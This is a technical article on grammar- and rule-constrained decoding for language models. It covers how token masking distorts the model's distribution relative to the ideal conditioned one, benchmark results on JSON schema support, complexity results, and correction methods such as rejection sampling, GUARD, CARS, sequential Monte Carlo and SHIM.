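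Masking does not make the content true. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2 for the year Noam Chomsky was born and allowed only years beginning with 19. The output was 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

### How many real schemas the software can handle

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from GitHub projects, the Washington Post and other sources, and tested six masking tools on most of them. They counted the schemas that each tool accepted without an error, and then those for which the output passed a separate validator. These are the results for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

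| Tool | Schemas accepted | Valid output | Valid share of accepted schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI's service | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service used its own model, while the others used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so their rates of valid output are not strictly comparable. Timeouts also counted as failures, which is the main reason Outlines scored low. OpenAI accepted very few of these schemas, but its output was valid for all the ones it accepted. On GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields, its output was valid for 92% of those it accepted.

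Passing a validator once does not show that a checker is sound, or that it is complete, meaning that it accepts every output that meets the requirement. Geng and colleagues tested for both kinds of error with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has examples of valid and invalid data for 45 groups of features. XGrammar let invalid data through in 38 groups, Outlines in eight, llama.cpp in seven and Guidance in one. But XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only three groups, against 25 to 42 for the others. It apparently accepted nearly every schema and left some conditions unenforced. The other tools more often returned an error when they could not handle a schema, which is much better for a developer relying on a guarantee.

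Researchers also fall back on weaker rules in their own experiments. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a script could not convert five of the test schemas into grammars, so for those five the decoder enforced only general JSON syntax.

The coverage figures date from January 2025, and OpenAI's service has improved since. Moskal and colleagues report that it had switched to llguidance by May 2025. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop study by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, ran the same benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. With reasoning on, masking gave valid output for 33.4% of the GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, up from 9%.

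They compared masking with a simpler method, in which the model writes JSON freely and an ordinary validator checks it. If the JSON fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times.

| Model | Method | Valid at first attempt | Valid after retries | Time per schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | masking | 50.2% | none made | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano | validate and retry | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
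| Gemini 2.5 Flash | masking | 77.9% | none made | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | validate and retry | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* summarizes this as 95% coverage for retrying, which typically adds one to three seconds per schema, and as little as 50% for masking. The 50% is a low estimate even for GPT-5 nano, whose results with reasoning average about 64% when weighted by the number of schemas in each dataset.

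Most of the advantage existed before any retry. Both models wrote valid JSON on the first attempt more often without a mask than with one, probably because the masking services refused many of the schemas. The error messages added little, since retrying without them reached 94% and 97%. The messages helped more on difficult schemas, raising GPT-5 nano from 91.7% to 95.5% on the GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

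None of this contradicts the proof, which applies only where the checker matches the rule. Retrying until an output passes also gives a guarantee, as it does in Kim and colleagues' method. A validator is easier to get right than a mask because it checks finished text and doesn't have to predict whether a fragment can be completed. But the program may end without an answer, which would happen often with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, since it was right 13% of the time on those GitHub schemas.

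Lee and colleagues accept that masking may still be better for unfamiliar formats, or when a reply must arrive quickly and in one attempt. They also note that the benchmark gives every schema equal weight, while real use may be concentrated on easier ones. On schemas for function calls, GPT-5 nano reached 97.0% with masking, close to the 98.8% it reached with retries. A developer can combine the two by masking whatever the engine supports and validating the result against the full schema.

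### Rules that go beyond grammar

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a theoretical limit, which is that context-free grammars can't express everything in JSON Schema. But these grammars can express some of their examples, such as minimum string lengths. A length limit is a bounded repetition, and Li and colleagues compile such limits into their grammars. Conditions that link fields are harder. A grammar can give each combination of conditions its own branch, but ten independent yes-or-no conditions would require 1,024 branches.

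No pushdown automaton can check certain other rules. A standard example is the rule that a run of a's must be followed by equally long runs of b's and c's. The automaton can match the b's to the a's by removing one stack entry for each b, but the stack is then empty and no longer records how many c's must follow.

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo) enforces rules of this kind with Answer Set Grammars, which combine a grammar with logical conditions and background facts. In a planning task, these conditions could forbid a robot from picking up a block that has another block on top of it. The typing rules of programming languages also depend on context.

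A valid plan may still fail to reach the goal, so SEM-CTRL adds Monte Carlo tree search over tokens. The search tries out continuations, scores where they lead, and spends more effort on the promising ones. Unlike a sampler that only moves forward, it can back out of a bad choice, but it takes more computation than writing a single continuation. Albinhassan and colleagues tested the method on artificial grammars, combinatorial puzzles, JSON and planning. They report that, without fine-tuning, it let small models outperform larger ones, including o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and that every output was valid under the rules.

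Someone has to write the rules for each task, and the guarantee covers only those rules. If they forget to state that the robot can hold only one block at a time, a plan in which it holds two will pass.

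## What preserving the model means: the ideal constrained distribution

Token masking prevents invalid outputs, but it can also change how often each valid output appears. To measure that change, researchers can compare the results with a distribution that produces only valid outputs and otherwise stays as close as possible to the base model. This distribution is easy to define, but sampling from it token by token is much harder, and for some rules probably no fast program can do it.

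### The closest distribution that obeys the rule

Take every output the base model could write, delete the invalid ones, and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. The result is the ideal constrained distribution:

p(y | C) = p(y) × 1[y ∈ C] / p(C)

Here 1[y ∈ C] is 1 if y meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and p(C) is the total probability of all valid outputs.

In the three-word toy model described earlier, suppose the second word must be "dog". Texts beginning "The dog" have probability 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and texts beginning "A dog" have probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. So p(C) is 0.25, and dividing by it gives ideal probabilities of 0.84 for "The dog" and 0.16 for "A dog". Masking instead gives them 0.6 and 0.4, because it leaves the first word's probabilities unchanged when neither option breaks the rule, and then forces "dog".

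The definition divides every valid output's probability by the same number, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same. This is one sense in which the model's abilities can survive. Kim and colleagues give the example of a base model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa". If both sentences meet the constraint, the first is still 100 times as likely as the second.

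Kim and colleagues also prove that, among all distributions that always obey the rule, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Let q be any such distribution. For a valid output, p(y) = p(C) × p(y | C), so log(q(y)/p(y)) equals log(q(y)/p(y | C)) plus log(1/p(C)). Averaging over the outputs of q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(· | C)) + log(1/p(C)).

The last term is the same for every q. The first is never negative, and is zero only when q is the ideal distribution.

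The ideal distribution is as close to the base model as any method that always obeys the rule can get, but it may still be far away. If half of the base model's outputs are valid, the ideal distribution's KL divergence from the base model is log 2 = 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one output in a thousand is valid, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

A simple way to sample exactly from the ideal distribution is to draw complete outputs from the base model until one is valid. This takes 1/p(C) attempts on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the SQLite database engine, and only 2 of 500 files fitted their grammar. At that rate, a developer would need about 250 attempts per file. To produce a valid file in one pass, the program needs the right probability for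 each token.

### The correct probability for the next token

Let h(prefix) be the completion probability, the chance that the base model, continuing from the prefix without any mask, ends in a valid output. The chance that it writes the token v next and then ends in a valid output is p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v). Dividing by the overall chance of a valid ending gives the probability of v in the ideal distribution:

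p(v | prefix, C) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

In the toy model, h is 0.35 after "The" and 0.25 before the first word, so the rule gives "The" a probability of 0.6 × 0.35/0.25 = 0.84, as before.

The rule gives the correct probability for a whole valid output y. When we multiply it over all the tokens of y, each h in a numerator cancels the h in the next denominator, which leaves p(y) × h(y) / h(nothing). A finished valid output has h = 1, and h(nothing) is p(C), so the product is p(y)/p(C).

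Alpay and Senturk identify the rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory for conditioning a random process on a later event. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls h the expected future grammaticality, and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls it future validity.

Masking replaces h with a yes-or-no test of whether any valid completion exists. A token passes this test whether the model would go on to finish correctly almost always or only once in a million attempts. Alpay and Senturk, as well as Nie and colleagues, prove that masking gives the ideal probabilities at a step only if h is the same for every allowed token. Alpay and Senturk also prove that, at any one step, the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the ideal ones is at most the logarithm of the largest h among the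 allowed tokens divided by the smallest.

Even a ban on a single word can make h vary. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the word "malaria". The ideal distribution makes an opening such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, because the model would often continue it with the banned word. Masking leaves the opening as likely as before and blocks the word only when it would come next, when the sentence has few good endings left.

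### A worked example with seventeen valid strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Park and colleagues in which the distortion is easy to calculate. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. These 17 valid strings have a total probability of 17/32, so the ideal distribution gives each of them probability 1/17.

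Masking allows both bits at the first step and leaves each with probability 1/2. After a 0, it forces four more zeros. The masked model therefore generates 00000 half the time and each of the other valid strings 1/32 of the time.

The next-token rule corrects this at the first step. After a 0, h is 1/16, the probability that the unconstrained model writes four more zeros. After a 1, h is 1, because every continuation is valid. Before the first bit, h is 17/32.

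| First bit | Probability with masking | h after this bit | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 × 1 / (17/32) = 16/17 |

Masking is correct after the first bit. If the string began with 0, the rule and the mask both force another 0, and if it began with 1, h is 1 for both bits.

The KL divergence of the ideal distribution from the masked one has one term for 00000 and sixteen equal terms for the rest:

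KL(ideal‖masked) = 1/17 × ln((1/17)/(1/2)) + 16/17 × ln((1/17)/(1/32)) = −0.126 + 0.595 ≈ 0.47 nats

The masked distribution is also further from the base model than it needs to be. The ideal lies ln(32/17) = 0.63 nats from the base model, and the masked distribution lies 1.39 nats from it.

Longer strings make the distortion worse. With 20 bits and the same kind of rule, masking still produces the all-zero string half the time, although that string's ideal probability is 1 in 524,289.

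### The gap in real models

Nie and colleagues measured the gap between Qwen3-8B's masked and ideal distributions for rules with few enough valid outputs to calculate the ideal distribution exactly. They used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common. In the five-bit example, it is 1/2 − 1/17 = 0.44. For small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep, it was 0.996.

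The bracket result is an extreme case, since unconstrained Qwen3-8B writes a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. In its comparison of correction methods, the same paper reports a distance of 0.418 for the same language, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. But even the JSON figures are large for languages with so few strings.

Nie and colleagues also prove that speculative decoding doesn't remove the distortion. Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up generation, in which a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Engineers call it lossless because the accepted tokens follow the main model's distribution, but when a mask is applied, they follow the masked distribution instead.

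Kim and colleagues tested this distortion on ordinary prose. They had Gemma-2B write 30-token texts, and about 0.23% of the texts contained the word "amazing". To make every text contain it, they let the model write freely and forced "amazing" as the last token if it hadn't yet appeared. The ideal distribution had a KL divergence of 6.06 from the result. This is close to ln(1/0.0023) = 6.07 because the ideal distribution multiplies the probability of texts that use the word naturally by 1/0.0023, about 435, while the forcing program leaves their probability unchanged. Well over 99% of the program's texts therefore have "amazing" stuck on the end.

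### Why completion probabilities are hard to compute

Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵³ continuations of 30 tokens. Several theorems suggest that no shortcut for computing this sum works in every case.

The theorems refer to the complexity classes P, NP and #P. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. The standard NP problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a given logical formula true. Counting the choices that make it true is at least as hard, and belongs to #P, a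 class of counting problems.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) note in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* that exact conditioning is intractable even for a rule as simple as "the sentence ends with 'dog'". They rely on Dan Roth's 1993 result that counting the solutions of logical formulas is hard even for very restricted kinds of formula.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, make the connection between counting and text generation explicit. Their proof starts from a formula with m variables and builds a model around it. The model first writes m fair bits, one value for each variable. If these values make the formula true, it ends the output immediately. Otherwise it writes one more token, chosen at random from two, and then ends. The rule is only that the output must have length m + 1, counting the end token. The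 valid outputs are then exactly the solutions of the formula, each with probability 1/2ᵐ, so

p(C) = (number of solutions) / 2ᵐ.

A program that could compute p(C), the value of h before the first token, could therefore count the solutions. Each step of the model is easy to compute, and the checker only has to count to m + 1. The dog rule is hard for the same reason, because one could build a model whose output ends with "dog" exactly when the bits solve the formula.

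Greedy decoding and beam search look for a probable output instead of drawing one at random, but Pachet and Roy show that finding the most probable output is hard too. In their model, a solution leads to an output with probability 1/2ᵐ. A non-solution splits its probability between the two extra tokens, so each of its outputs has half as much. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the most probable output has probability 1/2ᵐ. Finding that output is thus NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. They also consider whether any output of a given length has at least a given probability. Deciding this is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also in NP, because a program can check a proposed output by multiplying its token probabilities.

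Pachet and Roy's rule is very simple and their model is contrived. Nie and colleagues instead use a very simple model, in which a token's probability doesn't depend on the tokens before it, and prove that computing h exactly is still #P-hard for context-free grammars in general.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P differs from NP, there are a base model and a rule, both computable in polynomial time, for which no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the ideal distribution. Under that assumption, a developer cannot always avoid computing h by training a new polynomial-time model whose ordinary next-token probabilities match the ideal distribution.

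The proof uses texts that consist of a formula, a # sign and a proposed solution, such as

x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0

The formula requires that x1 is true, x2 is false, or x3 is true, and that at least one of x1 and x3 is false. The values 1 1 0 meet both conditions, while 0 1 0 fails the first. The base model can write any text of this form, whether or not its solution is correct. The rule accepts only texts with a correct solution, and checking a solution is quick.

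Suppose a polynomial-time model matched the ideal distribution. As the start of a text, it would give any formula that has a solution a probability above zero, and any other formula a probability of zero, because no valid text begins with a formula that has no solution. Checking this probability would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which is impossible if P differs from NP.

The argument depends only on which texts have a probability above zero, so it also rules out a fast mask that avoids every dead end without excluding valid texts. Such a mask would have to determine, before the # sign, whether the formula has a solution. Premise 1 therefore fails here for unfinished output, even though a program can easily check any finished text.

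Part of the difficulty comes from writing left to right. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from earlier work, a text that gives a number followed by its prime factors. A program that can write in any order can pick the primes first and multiply them. A left-to-right model that carries only the text from step to step must write the number first and then factor it, so it can't be fast unless factoring is easy. This holds even if the model only has to sample its next token, not compute that token's probability, which is a weaker requirement than in Kim and colleagues' theorem.

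### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems all concern the worst case. They imply that it is very unlikely that one fast method can compute h for every model and every rule. But few users want text whose ending depends on solving a large logical formula, and h may be easy to estimate for the rules they do use.

The ideal distribution is easy to compute exactly for some rules. If a rule specifies only how the output must begin, a program can supply the opening and let the base model continue. If there are few valid outputs, a program can run the model on each of them and add up the probabilities. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON languages of up to 2,000 strings, and multiplying by h removed the gap except for rounding error.

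How hard it is to compute h also depends on the base model. In an n-gram model, the next token depends only on the last few tokens. If the rule is a finite automaton, a program can combine the model's states with the automaton's and compute h once for each combination and remaining length. Neural language models take the whole preceding text into account, so they have no such small set of states.

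Some quantities that are hard to compute exactly can still be approximated well. Sun and Meel (2026) study nondeterministic automata, in which one token can lead from a state to several others, in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. Counting the strings of a given length that such an automaton accepts is #P-complete, because one string can follow several paths and a simple sum counts it more than once. But a randomised method can estimate the count to any desired relative accuracy in polynomial time. Sun and Meel extend this method to completion probabilities by replacing the language model with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model with a fixed number of states, trained on the language model's output. Their error bound applies to the hidden Markov model, so the estimates may still be wrong where it differs from the language model.

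The smaller h is, the more accurately it must be estimated. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate at a step is within δ of the true value, and the masked average of h is h̄, then the total variation distance from the ideal at that step is at most δ/(h̄ − δ). With h̄ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02. With h̄ at one in ten million, the bound is useful only if δ is far smaller than one in ten million. Methods based on resampling and lookahead therefore have an easier task when the base model often obeys the rule on its own.

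Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a requested syllable count by one, but the theorems don't establish this. A model that merely follows an instruction doesn't condition on the rule, and it may be bad at counting syllables.

### When the base model's valid outputs are poor

The ideal distribution keeps the base model's relative probabilities even where they are bad. If the model had favoured Africa in the potato example, the ideal distribution would favour it by the same ratio. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues explain that distortion should harm their results "if we assume that the LM is good" at the task.

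Their own task suits the assumption well. They used the SQLite files for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing needs varied inputs, so a sampler that keeps producing the same few valid files is of little use. Samples closer to the ideal distribution led the fuzzers to run more of the tested code than masked samples did, both in SQLite and in libxml2, a library for reading XML files.

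The assumption is much weaker when valid outputs are rare. Suppose a program accepts only "true" or "false", and the base model answers a question "Yes" with probability 0.90, "false" with 0.02 and "true" with 0.01. The ideal distribution excludes "Yes" as invalid, so it answers "false" two-thirds of the time, even though the base model answers affirmatively at least 91% of the time. Masking gives the same result here, so correcting its distortion would not help.

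A better prompt, one that asks for "true" or "false", might move most of the model's probability from "Yes" to "true". This would change p and therefore the ideal distribution. Each prompt has its own ideal, and closeness to the base model doesn't determine which prompt to use.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model to write better valid outputs instead of matching the ideal distribution. During training, the model writes several valid candidates for each input, and a frozen copy of the base model gives each one two scores. The first is the candidate's average log-probability per token, given the input. The second measures how well the base model can reconstruct the input from the candidate, which penalises vague answers that would fit almost any input. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring candidates more likely, with a penalty for moving too far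 from the base model.

They compared the retrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model with methods that draw ten masked samples from the original and reweight them towards the ideal distribution. When translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language, the retrained model scored 0.554 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Two reweighting methods scored 0.302 and 0.236, below the 0.339 of ordinary greedy masking. When finding the names of people, places and organisations, the retrained model scored 0.577 and the reweighting methods scored 0.511 and 0.578. When classifying scientific abstracts, the retrained model scored 0.400 and reweighting scored 0.442.

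This tests the ideal distribution imperfectly, because ten samples approximate it only roughly and the reweighting methods added their own scores for faithfulness to the input. Training on the first score alone is a more direct test, since that score rewards only probability under the base model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this training raised performance on finding names from 0.435 to 0.597 but lowered performance on classifying abstracts from 0.384 to 0.288. The base model's probabilities were therefore a good guide to quality for finding names but a bad one for classifying abstracts.

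Tuccio and colleagues acknowledge that each new grammar requires retraining the model. Retraining also does not always produce the best output. On the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search with the original weights scored 0.857 for finding names, while the retrained model scored 0.787 with greedy decoding.

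## Coming closer to the ideal distribution: resampling and lookahead

Several methods come closer to the ideal distribution than masking does, but they need more computation. Some draw extra texts from the base model and then discard or reweight them. Others train a small auxiliary model to estimate h, the chance that an unfinished text will end up valid, and then generate each output in a single pass.

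### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the base model until one is valid. It samples exactly from the ideal distribution and does not require an estimate of h. It takes 1/p(C) attempts on average, which is 2 if half of the base model's outputs are valid and 1,000 if one in a thousand is. At p(C) = 0.5, fewer than 1% of requests need more than seven attempts. At p(C) = 0.001, 37% need more than 1,000 attempts, and 1% need more than 4,600.

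A program can run attempts in parallel to save time, though not computation. It can also abandon an attempt as soon as the checker finds that no valid ending remains. This saves a lot when mistakes come early, as with a wrong first character in JSON, but nothing when a text must contain "amazing" somewhere in its 30 tokens, because the word could still be the last one.

### Training a better proposal

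Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by training a copy of the base model to write valid outputs more often. Their method, GUARD, then applies rejection sampling to the copy. Let g be the ideal distribution, a′ the trained copy, g′ the distribution of the outputs that pass the check, and AR the acceptance rate, meaning the share of the copy's outputs that are valid. For a valid output, g′(y) = a′(y)/AR, so log(g(y)/a′(y)) equals log(g(y)/g′(y)) minus log(AR). Averaging over the outputs of g gives

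KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(AR).

The first term on the right measures the distortion in the final outputs, and −log(AR) increases as more samples are rejected. Neither can be negative, so training that makes the left side small keeps both of them small. If the copy is identical to the base model, the distortion is zero and the left side equals −log(AR). Training introduces some distortion but greatly reduces the number of attempts.

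In the "amazing" experiment, the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the average number of attempts from 435 to 2.4. The ideal distribution had a KL divergence of 0.633 from the outputs, compared with 6.06 for the program that forced "amazing" onto the end. Adding −ln(0.416) = 0.88 to the 0.633 to account for rejection gives a total of about 1.5 nats, down from 6.07 for the untrained model.

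The training method, distributional policy gradient, samples texts from the copy and makes the valid ones more likely. Each valid text is weighted by p(y)/a′(y), so the update is strongest for texts that are more probable under the base model than under the copy. This pushes the copy towards the ideal distribution instead of towards whatever valid text is easiest to produce. Because the copy would at first produce almost no valid texts to learn from, Kim and colleagues began with texts written in response to the prompt "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" and fine-tuned the copy on the valid ones.

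Training GUARD used 800,000 sampled texts. Since GUARD saves about 432 attempts per output, it makes up for those samples after about 1,850 outputs, not counting the compute used for the weight updates. A new rule requires another round of training.

Prompting alone also gave a high acceptance rate, but it changed what the model wrote. "Amazing" tended to appear near the start, and the texts were more alike. The average similarity between pairs of texts, measured by another language model, was 0.488 with prompting, 0.372 with GUARD and 0.365 under the ideal distribution.

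Kim and colleagues' other experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories. The model was given a sad opening and had to end the story with a sentence that an emotion classifier scored above 0.98 for joy. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, which reduced the average number of attempts per accepted story from 200 to 3.3. The stories were about as varied as under the ideal distribution, with an average similarity to one another of 0.868 compared with 0.876. Prompting produced less varied stories, with an average similarity of 0.956. As with any learned scorer, the guarantee covers only the classifier's score, so an accepted ending may not actually be joyful.

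### Learning from mistakes

Plain rejection sampling can make the same mistake again and again. Two methods avoid this by keeping a record.

ASAp, Park and colleagues' algorithm for grammar-aligned decoding, starts as ordinary masking, which in effect assumes that h is 1 after every allowed token. Each time ASAp generates a text, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates of h along that path. In the five-bit example, masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. After ASAp generates 00000 once, its estimate of h after the first 0 falls to the true value of 1/16, and every later draw is exact.

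Real grammars have many more paths, and the estimate for an untried path stays at 1. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues explain that ASAp's estimates approach h from above, so its outputs match the ideal distribution only in the limit of many samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats ASAp as a form of sampling without replacement and points out that it works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When the invalid probability is spread over many errors, ASAp has to encounter each one before removing it, and does little better than rejection sampling.

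*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents CARS, a method that is as exact as rejection sampling. It samples texts without masking, records the invalid beginnings it finds, and subtracts their probability so that it never generates them again. Suppose the first attempt in the five-bit example begins with 01, which no valid string does. This beginning has probability 1/4. Removing it raises the probability of every valid string from 1/32 to 1/24, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The share of attempts that succeed rises from 17/32, or 53%, to 17/24, or 71%.

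### Reweighting valid texts

Other methods correct for masking by giving each text a weight, which is its probability under the base model divided by its probability under masking. Masking divides by the allowed mass at each step, so the weight is the product of the allowed masses over the whole text. In the five-bit example, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 because the mask removes half the probability at four of its five steps. Every other valid string has a weight of 1.

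A Markov chain method keeps one valid text and repeatedly draws a possible replacement. It always accepts a replacement with an equal or higher weight. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. In the five-bit example, it always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to 00000 only one time in 16. After five draws, the probability of 00000 has fallen from 50% to 6.9%, close to the ideal 5.9%.

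The same approach can be slow for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues tried it with a trained copy whose accepted outputs were still about 2 nats from the ideal. They compared distributions only by where "amazing" appeared, which underestimates the full divergence. Halving this divergence took 10 times as much computation as GUARD's simple rejection, and reducing it to a tenth took 50 times as much. Quasi-rejection sampling, which also discards some valid texts of the kinds the copy writes too often, took only 1.36 times as much to halve it and almost 10 times as much to reduce it to a tenth.

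**Sequential Monte Carlo** applies the weights while the texts are still unfinished. The program writes, say, 32 masked texts in parallel. After each token, it weights every text by its allowed mass and draws a new set of 32 in proportion to the weights, copying some texts and dropping others. In the five-bit example, about 16 texts start with 0. At the second bit, each of these has half the weight of the others, so redrawing leaves about 11. By the end about two remain, close to the ideal share of 1/17. Lew and colleagues applied the method to constrained generation in 2023 and called it SMC steering.

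The result matches the ideal distribution only as the number of parallel texts grows. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) object in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* that such methods have no guaranteed rate of convergence and that their results often vary a lot. The weights are also all equal, and so carry no information, until the mask removes something. Suppose the mask acts only on the thirtieth token, to force "amazing" into texts that lack it. With 100 parallel texts, there is a 79% chance that none contains the word naturally, and redrawing cannot create one that does.

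**Resampling around an unconstrained text.** Ahmed and colleagues begin with a text generated without any mask. The base model scores every text that differs from it by one token, which gives token probabilities at each position given the rest of the text. The program then treats the positions as independent, so it can apply the rule exactly and draw a valid text close to the original. It draws several candidates this way, weights them to correct for the approximation, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The output is always valid but follows the ideal distribution only in the limit of many candidates. The scoring takes a lot of compute, since a 20-token text has about 2.6 million one-token variants with a vocabulary of 128,000.

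Ahmed and colleagues used this method to ban a list of offensive words from the output of Llama 3 8B. They gave the model prompts likely to draw toxic replies and had an automated classifier rate several continuations of each. With no ban, 38.3% of the prompts had at least one continuation rated toxic, compared with 32.4% with ordinary masking and 28.0% with resampling. Masking and resampling enforced the same list and gave equally fluent text. Resampling probably did better because, unlike masking, it makes sentences that lead up to a banned word less likely.

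Their Sudoku result is less informative, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution and any method that guarantees valid output would find it. The constrained Llama model solved every puzzle, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9%.

All of these methods return only valid outputs. They differ in accuracy and in how often they run the base model:

| Method | Matches the ideal distribution | Use of the base model |
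|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | exactly | 1/p(C) texts per output on average |
| CARS | exactly | at most 1/p(C) texts on average, falling as it records more errors |
| GUARD | approximately | 1/AR texts from the trained copy, plus training for each rule |
| ASAp | in the limit of many outputs | one text per output, but early outputs are inaccurate |
| Markov chain | in the limit of many moves | at least one text per move |
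| Sequential Monte Carlo | in the limit of many parallel texts | one text for each parallel copy |
| Ahmed and colleagues' resampling | in the limit of many candidates | one text per candidate, plus scores for all its one-token variants |

### Estimating validity from the parser's state

A service that uses the same grammar for thousands of requests would do better to learn the correction once. Özgü and colleagues do this with SHIM, a small model that estimates h from information the masking software already has. This information comes mainly from the parser, which tracks where the text stands in the grammar, and the lexer, which tracks progress within the current symbol. Suppose the grammar has the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". After the model has written "bv", the parser has yet to receive a complete operator, but the lexer has narrowed the choice to these three.

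To train SHIM, Özgü and colleagues had the base model write 1,000 texts without a mask and ran each through the parser. For every token, they recorded the token, the parser and lexer states, and whether the finished text was valid. They then trained a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict validity from the token and the two states, which took at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by its estimate of h and rescales the results. The mask still blocks all other tokens, so the guarantee is unaffected.

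They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. These are averages over the 14 grammars, with divergence measured from the ideal distribution to each method's output:

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
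| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

Logistic regression was even faster than plain masking, probably because it avoided choices that forced long endings. ASAp, which converges to the ideal distribution as it draws more samples, was further from the ideal than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. One possible reason is that it lowers its estimates only for paths it has tried, so it starts to favour the untried ones. The limit of 100 samples also put it at a disadvantage, and Özgü and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. In a smaller comparison of efficiency alone, the Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output. CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid output and rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

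SHIM was less reliable on SQL, the database query language. With logistic regression, it came closer to the ideal distribution than masking on three of four queries, but on the fourth, which combined two tables, the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375. ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce a single output with the full SQL grammar.

More training data would not make SHIM exact, because two texts can leave the parser and lexer in the same states and still have different chances of ending in a valid output. SHIM also needs a base model that sometimes produces valid outputs. If only one output in a million were valid, 1,000 training texts would almost certainly include none.

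### Looking ahead with a simpler language model

Zhang and colleagues look ahead with a hidden Markov model instead of the base model. In this model, an unseen state changes at random from one token to the next, and each token depends only on the current state. Their system, Ctrl-G, trains this surrogate on many texts sampled from the base model and requires the rule to be written as a finite automaton. Because the surrogate and the automaton each have a fixed number of states, a program can compute the surrogate's completion probabilities exactly by working backwards from the end of the text.

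Let Hₜ(z, s) be the chance of a valid ending after t tokens, when the surrogate is in hidden state z and the automaton is in state s. At the maximum length, H is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. For earlier positions,

Hₜ(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(x | z′) × Hₜ₊₁(z′, s′),

summed over every next hidden state z′ and every next token x, where s′ is the automaton's state after x.

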